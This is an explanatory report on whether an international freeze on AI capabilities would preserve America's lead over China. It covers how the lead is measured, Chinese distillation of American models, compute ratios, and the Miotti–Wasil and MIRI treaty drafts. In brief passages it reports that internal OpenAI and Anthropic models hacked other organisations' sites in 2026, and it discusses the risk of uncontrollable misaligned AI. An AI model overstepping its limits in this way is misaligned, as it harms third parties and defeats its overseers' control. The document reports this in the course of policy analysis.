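# Freezing AI capabilities in place, and whether a freeze preserves the leader's advantage

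## What is a capability freeze, and what is the lead-loss problem?

A capability freeze is a rule that stops artificial intelligence (AI) systems from advancing beyond a set level of capability. People who favour one mostly want time to work out how to keep very capable systems under human control before anybody builds them. The United States has the most capable AI, and China comes second. The main worry about a freeze is that a country that stops while it is ahead may no longer be ahead when the freeze ends.

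Joe Carlsmith described both a capability freeze and the lead-loss problem in March 2026, in the tenth essay of a series on the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He works at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, but writes in a personal capacity. He allows that a regime could in principle "simply freeze everyone in their existing place". In practice, he would not be surprised if democratic countries that were ahead lost some or all of their lead through restraint.

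He describes two ways the leader could lose its advantage. Democratic countries might regulate their own companies in ways that authoritarian countries do not match. Or an international agreement might give authoritarian countries time to catch up and some of the leader's technical knowledge. The knowledge would leak because someone has to judge when the next step of development is safe enough to allow (Carlsmith calls this greenlighting), and an international body cannot judge an American project without seeing how it works. If some of the body's staff are Chinese, or secretly work for China, American officials will assume that the methods reach Beijing at once. A leading country that shared its methods freely would be "basically cancelling whatever algorithmic lead they have", which goes well beyond stopping in place.

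The lead-loss problem is the risk that restraint shrinks or reverses the advantage of the party that restrains itself. Carlsmith states it cautiously, without estimating the size of the loss, and he still thinks restraint deserves serious effort. He criticizes people in AI safety who talk as though the trade-off did not exist.

### The terms of the debate

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, capping or stopping the development of more capable AI, usually for safety. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith lists it as one of three things a civilisation needs to handle AI well, alongside progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a mild example from the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their internal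 models had hacked other organisations' sites. Both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards.

A freeze is the strict form of restraint. For example, the United States and China might agree that nobody trains a model more capable than the best one that exists when they sign. Under that rule, the follower could still catch up while the leader could not advance. The freeze in Carlsmith's passage would instead stop each party at the level it had already reached.

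A lead is the advantage of the party with the most capable AI over the party behind it, and its size depends on how it is measured. If the best Chinese model in September matches the score of the best American model in January, the American lead is eight months by that measure. The gap between the two countries in computing power might be much larger or much smaller.

Computing power, or compute, is what developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), so a company that runs twice as many identical chips for the same number of days uses twice the compute. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that gives the same capability for less compute, such as a new training procedure that reaches last year's test score on half the chips.

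A follower can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, to gain some of a rival's ability without repeating the rival's work. According to the Center for American Progress, White House officials accused Chinese companies of doing this after Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

Verification means checking that a party keeps to an agreement, for instance by sending inspectors to count the chips in a data centre. Chips are relatively easy to check because a few companies dominate the supply chain, and large clusters need buildings and a lot of electricity. Research on algorithms leaves inspectors much less to find. The United States might be satisfied that China has built no new data centres and still not know whether a secret state project is improving its algorithms on unmonitored compute. Carlsmith counts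 this among his biggest uncertainties about any international regime, and it is one reason why freezing everyone in place would be difficult.

### Restraint by one party and by several

A single company or country can restrain itself on its own. If it is far enough ahead, it can slow down and use the extra time for safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can also slow or stop knowing that others will pass it, which he calls "dropping out of the race". It might do that because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on the others. It can still publish safety research after falling behind.

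Burning a lead is deliberate lead loss, and it gives a party only as much time as the lead contains, which is very little in a close race. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Dropping out has a different weakness, which is that the parties still in the race pose the same danger the cautious one wanted to avoid.

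This is why there is interest in collective restraint, in which several parties slow down together, either by agreement or because an authority makes them. Within one country, that authority already exists. A regulator can require each company to show that its next system is safe before building it, roughly as aviation authorities certify aircraft, and the companies can still compete and keep their trade secrets from one another. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this kind of domestic regulation. But a country's laws apply only within its borders, and no government has authority over both the United States and China.

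The options for a freeze between countries range from a voluntary treaty to coercion. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for a treaty to halt further AI progress, which the US and China would both promote. He contrasts this with the "entente" that Amodei sketched in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage, partly by keeping chips from its adversaries, and then offers a share of the benefits to countries that support its strategy. The lead-loss problem is worst for the more voluntary options. A coalition that coerces others needs its lead and intends to keep it, but it also runs a higher risk of war and concentrates a worrying amount of power.

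Countries sometimes hold back from a technology without a treaty or threat. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points to human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which countries barely pursue even though doing so might make them more competitive. But most people who want to pause AI have an agreement in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites the campaign group Pause AI, whose central demand is a treaty that China also signs.

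### Why anyone wants the time

The case for a freeze rests mainly on the fact that safety research takes time. If developers reach each new level of capability before anyone knows how to make it safe, they will eventually build something they cannot control, and Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that this would kill or disempower everyone. He wants the extra time to go mainly to alignment research, with AI systems doing much of it because human specialists are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book he discusses, would first use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade.

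Carlsmith offers a rough calculation of how long a delay is worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is a risk of 0.75% per person, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Suppose that safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would eliminate both risks. For someone concerned with the survival of civilisation, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 percentage point. For someone concerned with people now alive, it must lower that risk by about 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a delay of some years would easily meet this condition, but a delay of decades might not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now living, concludes that the delay should last a few years at most. Both calculations assume a freeze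 that works perfectly and ends when it should.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for something of similar length. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He argues that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The freeze or slowdown at issue would therefore last for years, and whatever protects the leader's position would have to work for that long.

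### Why anyone minds losing the lead

The fear is that AI could bring authoritarian rule that nobody can later undo. Carlsmith describes authoritarian countries using AI to gain outsized power, up to permanent military and economic dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the military case in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*. He compared the advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons, and thought a dictatorship could use it for conquest abroad and total control at home. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," Amodei wrote in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January. His company, Anthropic, takes the same position in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028.

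The worry predates these statements. In December 2022, Grace responded to the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States, so the outcome would depend on the competence and values of people elsewhere. Alexander saw the same problem among companies, since only the careful ones would listen to such a campaign.

Aschenbrenner adds that a lead itself helps safety, because rivals who are level have no spare time for precautions and will feel forced to drop them. On this view, a badly designed freeze could end with a closer and therefore more dangerous race.

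Some people in AI safety set this concern aside because they doubt that lasting tyranny could be nearly as bad as extinction, or doubt that anyone, democratic or not, could control a superintelligence, in which case it hardly matters who builds it first. Carlsmith is not persuaded that either doubt justifies ignoring the problem. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a different objection. He accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it has to be, and how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination when factories, energy and alliances also count. That last step is the weakest part of the case for guarding the lead. If it fails, the leader would lose some money and prestige by giving up a few months, but it could lose much more if the step holds. Carlsmith himself warns that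 talk of a decisive advantage could do harm if it is misleading, and perhaps even if it is accurate.

### Who the "democratic leader" is

In this debate the phrase chiefly means the United States, and specifically a handful of its companies. Many people dispute the label. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's September essay an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, by the freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci, makes the more practical objection that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. Falcucci would rather start from what both sides stand to lose.

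An authoritarian lead in AI might be dangerous, but some of those who warn of it would profit from a freeze that preserved the present order. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration to tell the new president that America must win the "AI war". Voters do not run the companies that hold the lead, and in the essay that Axios covered, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, admitting that this was awkward for him to say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether such an industry should police itself, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A freeze that held every company in place would keep Anthropic's rivals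 behind it.

### How the question reached politics in 2026

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". "Pacing" was that year's term for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the first day; the blogger Simon Willison gives 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that companies and countries feel pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By early September Pachocki was writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly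 at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Within days Amodei published his essay, which proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. His plan is a slowdown, not a freeze, since he says that pacing does not mean halting training. He also argues that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice the American lead. Alberto notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Trump refused, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

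## How large is the American lead over China, and what is it made of?

The best Chinese models perform about as well as the best American ones did seven months earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives that as the average since 2023, and other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between three and nine months. American companies have far more compute, which by itself would probably put them about a year ahead. Chinese companies seem to offset much of this disadvantage by learning from American models.

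### What the evaluators found

Epoch combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each Chinese model, it calculates how much earlier an American model first reached the same score. American companies have built every model at the top of the index since 2023. The Chinese lag has varied widely around its average, from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

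In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it lagged leading American models by about eight months. It was the most capable Chinese model the agency had tested. CAISI adapted its method from educational testing, where a statistical model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. CAISI used AI models in place of students. A model with ability θ has a σ(θ − δ) chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

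On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so if V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 level with American models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably better evidence of general ability. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency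 has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index from Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap where CAISI shows a widening one. This casts more doubt on whether the gap is widening than on the estimate that it is eight months.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a narrowing gap, but only in cyber skills and only for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, one technology executive said the gap was collapsing exponentially and would soon be gone.

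Results for the next Chinese model, Kimi K3, gave that forecast little support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the newest official evaluation, included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a second test, the models had to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so in about 20. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare what the models can do, not what ordinary customers can get from them. The assessment doesn't estimate the American lead in months.

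### Why a gap in scores can look much smaller

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that the performance gap between the US and China has "effectively closed", with the US still ahead by 2.7% (quoted in Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). That figure comes from scores on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one (The Next Web, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower score.

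That percentage means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to both scores would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing how often voters prefer the American model. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means winning about 56% of the votes.

A model that wins 56% of votes against another can be several months ahead of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that voters also preferred GPT-5 to its small version, GPT-5 mini, about 56% of the time. The two models are nearly six points apart on Epoch's index. Epoch AI calculates elsewhere that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six points is about five months of progress. Both models answer many everyday questions well, so voters may choose between those answers on style. The gap between the models is much clearer on difficult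 cyber and programming tasks.

Kimi K3 caused the same confusion in July. It took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI published their much less favorable results. On the broader Artificial Analysis ranking, Kimi K3 was third in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

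Even on a single index, the gap in points can also be out of line with the gap in months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months and by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points should equal seven months. The figures differ because progress comes in jumps, and one strong release can open a wide gap in points within weeks. The conversion also depends on how fast the leader improves. Models without the newer step-by-step reasoning methods improved by only six points a year, and at that pace the same eight points would equal 16 months. A slow-down would therefore change the lead in months even if the gap in points stayed the same.

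All these counts measure the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. Anyone designing a freeze needs the forward-looking figure, which is a forecast and much less certain.

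### Models the public has not seen

Evaluators usually date a model by its public release, which understates the American lead if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate, making nine.

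The two months are a personal estimate. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* describes the internal head start as a matter of weeks. But the gap between finishing a model and releasing it can be long. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected partners, so a count limited to public releases would leave it out. The correction also assumes that Chinese companies and the Chinese state have no strong unreleased models, which outsiders cannot easily check.

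### How the Institute for Progress divides up the lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has tried to estimate how much of the lead comes from compute and how much of it Chinese companies recover. ChinaTalk and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describe its reasoning.

1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
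2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months for China. It helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips would.
4. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, which is close to the lag that evaluators observe.

Each doubling of compute adds roughly the same amount of time to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings and gives a lead of only 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Quadrupling the chips is two doublings, which adds 6.5 months.

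The ratio of 16 is the first thing to question. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. By IFP's conversion, that would mean a lead of seven and a half months instead of 13. But the national figure is older and includes chips that don't belong to the leading laboratories, so the ratio of 16 is more relevant to a race between those laboratories. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also started from a fivefold American advantage and expected China to be three to six months behind.

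IFP also assumes that a chip is equally useful in either country. Chinese laboratories have a reputation for efficiency, deservedly in DeepSeek's case, but Epoch sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to find better methods faster than companies with a lot. Testing a new method takes chips, so the richer laboratories can run more tests. They can also pay junior researchers roughly twice as much and adopt whatever their rivals publish.

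The weakest step is the estimate of how much distillation helps. IFP based it partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model. Epoch found that the saving in those experiments ranged from several times less compute on a science test to hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. Across a broad set of skills, Epoch weakly favours a several-fold gain, which is consistent with IFP's factor of four but also with two or eight. A twofold gain would recover only 3.25 months and leave China almost ten months behind, while an eightfold gain would leave it about three months behind.

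IFP's estimate matches the observed lag, but if unreleased models put the true lag at nine months, distillation would explain only four of the 13. A ChinaTalk article makes that correction and also suggests that fast-following as a whole is probably worth more than 6.5 months, because Chinese laboratories copy methods and can buy training data for a fraction of the price a few months later. Added to a nine-month lag, that would put America's underlying advantage at over 15 months, rather than IFP's 13. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, which is a similar proportion to IFP's. These estimates suggest that distillation matters a great deal, but "half the lead" is a rough guess.

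### The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of harvesting the outputs of its Claude models. Toner (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had published on the subject. Anthropic counted more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. About 13 million of the exchanges came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, programming that a model carries out by itself over many steps.

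Anthropic's September report described much larger campaigns, in which five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million, mostly on software engineering and other long tasks. Anthropic may also have become better at spotting distillation since February, so the tenfold increase may overstate how much it grew.

Anthropic decides which exchanges count as distillation, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It also lobbies for tighter export controls, which are easier to justify if Chinese progress depends on theft. Some evidence doesn't come from Anthropic. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how to distil leading models, and some include techniques for avoiding detection. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. The FBI, the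 National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA officially made the accusation on 8 September, although they may have relied partly on what the accusing companies told them.

The volume is large enough to matter. Epoch notes that DeepSeek's R1 experiments needed only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words), and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. In another DeepSeek experiment, 800,000 examples from a stronger model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a message count does not measure how much a company learned. A strong reasoning model also needs a lot of trial-and-error practice, and a Chinese company has to supply its own chips for that.

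American companies have begun to defend themselves against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially valuable as training material, and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that its models refuse, so failed attempts cost money. It says these measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers who try to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

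No outsider appears to have confirmed these results, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of whom also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes code, users can still see every file it edits and every test it runs, and Chinese laboratories can train on that. The crackdown may be costing Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue, which suggests that the company takes the problem seriously.

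If the countermeasures against distillation work, the gap should widen as the benefit of older data wears off. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation. It will take several more model generations to tell whether distillation was worth half the lead.

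### Chips, energy, talent and what each country does with AI

Comparing the best models is a poor way to judge how much AI a country can run. A country can train one excellent model with a limited number of chips for a limited time, but it needs chips every day to serve millions of users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hold back a whole AI industry more than they hold back a single training run. The American lead is larger in computing power than in model quality. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies reduce the disadvantage by buying, smuggling and renting American chips, which should provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4% as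 much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is unsure about the longer run.

Many people believe that China has other strengths that will carry it past the United States. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, argues that these strengths do little for progress at the frontier:

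- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. Cheap power helps to run inefficient chips and cannot replace the advanced ones China lacks.
- Several prominent researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips to offer.
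- Chinese makes up about 1.1% of the text on the web, and China's large platforms keep their data from one another. Laboratories in both countries therefore train on much the same internet, and progress increasingly depends on specialised training data, where China's industry is young.

Qian is probably right about electricity, since a power station is no use to an AI company without chips. The argument about talent is strong for the next few years but weaker after that. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them now stay there. According to MeriTalk, Stanford's index also finds that the United States has become less attractive to foreign AI talent.

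The best argument against Qian is about how models are used once they exist. Anthropic otherwise holds that model intelligence matters most, but it warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services, and by selling cheap AI to the rest of the world. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a US House committee, described the "AI Plus" programme, through which the Chinese government wants to put AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. The argument is more direct for military use. Drones do not need the best model in the world, and Anthropic reports that the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

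Qian replies that people mistake Beijing's plans for achievements, and some commercial evidence supports this. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and wide deployment needs the same scarce chips as training. Qian is persuasive about who will build the most capable model next year. But Anthropic's warning is about power, which also depends on how quickly armies, factories and police forces adopt the models they already have. China could gain ground in adoption during a freeze, even if the gap in capabilities stayed the same.

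## Which kinds of freeze would hold everyone in place?

A freeze would preserve the current American lead only if each country had its own limit and both computing power and methods stopped improving. Most published proposals set a single limit for everybody, which either gives the follower time to catch up or stops the leader from building anything better than the follower can.

### A worked example

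Effective compute combines chips and methods in one number:

E = C × A

C is compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each unit of compute. A company can double E by using twice as many chips or by finding a training method that is twice as efficient.

The following numbers are illustrative and loosely based on the Institute for Progress's estimates. The leader has 16 units of compute and an efficiency of 1, so its effective compute is 16. The follower has 1 unit of compute, but learning from the leader's models gives it an efficiency of 4, so its effective compute is 4. At the normal pace, the follower needs 6.5 months to grow from 4 to 16, so effective compute doubles every 3.25 months.

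The example assumes that both sides grow equally fast and that equal effective compute gives equally capable models. Neither assumption is quite true, but they make each rule's effect easy to see. The table shows the effective compute behind each side's best usable model, with the leader's figure first.

| Rule | At the start | After 6.5 months | After 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 16 and 4 | 64 and 16 | 256 and 64 |
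| Common ceiling at 16 | 16 and 4 | 16 and 16 | 16 and 16 |
| Common ceiling at 4, better models withdrawn | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Common ceiling at 4, better models kept | 16 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 16 and 4 |
| Hold-in-place freeze | 16 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 16 and 4 |
| Common slow-down to half speed | 16 and 4 | 32 and 8 | 64 and 16 |

### What each rule does to the lead

Under a common ceiling at the leader's level, the leader loses its whole advantage in 6.5 months. If the freeze lasted two years, the two sides would be level for the last 17.5 months. After a three-month freeze, the leader would still be 3.5 months ahead. Raising the ceiling only postpones the loss. With a limit of 64, the leader would reach it after 6.5 months and the follower after 13.

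With a ceiling at the follower's level, the outcome depends largely on what happens to existing models. If the leader must withdraw its better model, the lead disappears on the day the rule takes effect. If the leader may keep using it, the lead survives only in that model, because every new model in either country must stay at 4 or below. A ceiling below the follower's level has the same effect, except that the follower also has an old model it cannot replace.

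A hold-in-place freeze needs unequal limits, 16 for the leader and 4 for the follower. Naval and missile treaties have set unequal limits before. The ratio of four lasts only if C and A both stand still or if both sides improve at exactly the same rate, which no treaty can guarantee. If the rule covers only chips and the follower doubles its efficiency, its effective compute rises from 4 to 8 and the gap shrinks to 3.25 months. If the rule covers only research, the follower gets the same result by doubling its chips.

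Negotiators would also have to establish what level each country had reached, counting models it had not released. Each country would have a reason to rush development before the agreed date, since a higher starting point would mean a higher limit for years.

Measuring a lead in months is confusing during such a freeze. After two years, the leader would have passed the follower's level 30.5 months earlier, but the follower would still need only 6.5 months at the normal pace to reach 16 once the freeze ended.

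If everyone slows to half speed, the ratio also stays at four, but the lead doubles in calendar time. Each doubling of effective compute would then take 6.5 months, so the follower would need 13 months to get from 4 to 16. The leader could therefore stop for up to 13 months to work on safety before the follower drew level, provided that the follower kept to half speed. Of the four rules, this is the closest to what Amodei wants, but it is hard to enforce because half speed would have to apply to research as well as chips.

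The slow-down has to be proportional for this to work. The same speed limit for everyone would slow only the leader if the leader normally improved faster than the limit and the follower did not. The follower would then gain ground every month compared with having no limit.

### What can a treaty freeze?

Ideally, a treaty would limit capability itself. The researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who drafted the most detailed freeze treaty so far would have preferred this, but rejected it because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late. Negotiators therefore have to choose something they can limit in advance, and whatever they choose, developers will still have other ways to improve capabilities.

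Proposed freezes usually cap the size of a training run, measured in FLOP. This cap is fairly easy to define, and inspectors with access to a data centre can check it. But developers can still find better algorithms, get more out of an old model through better prompting, and buy chips. A country that stockpiled chips during the freeze could start a far larger training run on the day the freeze ended.

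Freezing the stock of chips would protect the leader's largest advantage, which is 16 to 1 in the example. But owners could still move chips from serving customers to training, so the compute used for training could grow even with a fixed stock. AI chips also last only a few years. If each country may replace its old chips with better ones, its compute will keep growing even if the number of chips doesn't.

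Freezing research has the opposite weakness. Companies could keep scaling up their existing methods, and the follower could still learn methods that the leader had discovered before the freeze, which could substantially narrow the lead. To keep both sides where they are, the leader has to keep its existing methods secret as well as stop looking for new ones.

Developers could also agree to stop releasing new models while they went on building them. This might widen the lead, towards 13 months in the example, because the follower could not distil models it had no access to. But it would do little about the danger that motivates most people who want a freeze, since the models that hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026 were internal ones.

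Finally, governments could order companies to withdraw existing models. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. The best American models are closed, and many of the best Chinese ones are open-weight. An order to withdraw both would therefore remove the American models but leave copies of the Chinese ones in circulation. Americans could use those copies too, so the two countries would end up roughly level.

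A treaty that froze general-purpose models would probably still permit narrower systems. Carlsmith warns against treating AI progress as a single line, because a civilisation could restrict the most dangerous kinds of AI and keep developing others. This makes a freeze easier to tolerate, but it also means a country could improve its military or industrial position with software for drones or factories while the gap between countries' best chatbots stayed the same.

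### The first proposals for a global cap

The idea of a worldwide limit on training compute is older than the debate about pacing. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT, before the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. It also proposed a lower threshold, above which a company would have to show that its system was safe before building it. Miotti and Wasil had also drafted a treaty for the cap, and another group published a treaty blueprint the same year.

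Under the plan, only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a secure laboratory with scientists from every member country, could go above the cap. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people in all areas.) In the example, every company and country would stop at the ceiling, and only MAGIC could move on to 64. The leader would not keep its advantage, since the most capable AI would belong to a body it shared with the follower. How much influence the United States kept would depend on who ran MAGIC.

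Miotti and Wasil also saw that capability could rise under a fixed FLOP cap, so they wanted MAGIC to keep revising the cap as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled in a year, the cap would have to fall by two-thirds to hold capability steady.

They hoped that the United States or Britain would adopt a national cap first and that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but three years later no such treaty exists.

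### The MIRI treaty draft

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The team starts from Yudkowsky and Soares' argument that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It wants to postpone superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which it thinks might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto.

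The main limits are the same for everyone:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it may use only methods from an approved list.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, into a declared facility under international monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would be little use for training a forbidden model. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving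 vehicles.

The draft's upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a common ceiling below the follower's level. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They deliberately set it low, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. Miotti and Wasil had proposed the same figure two years earlier, but by the time of the draft, 10^24 FLOP could train a considerably more capable model.

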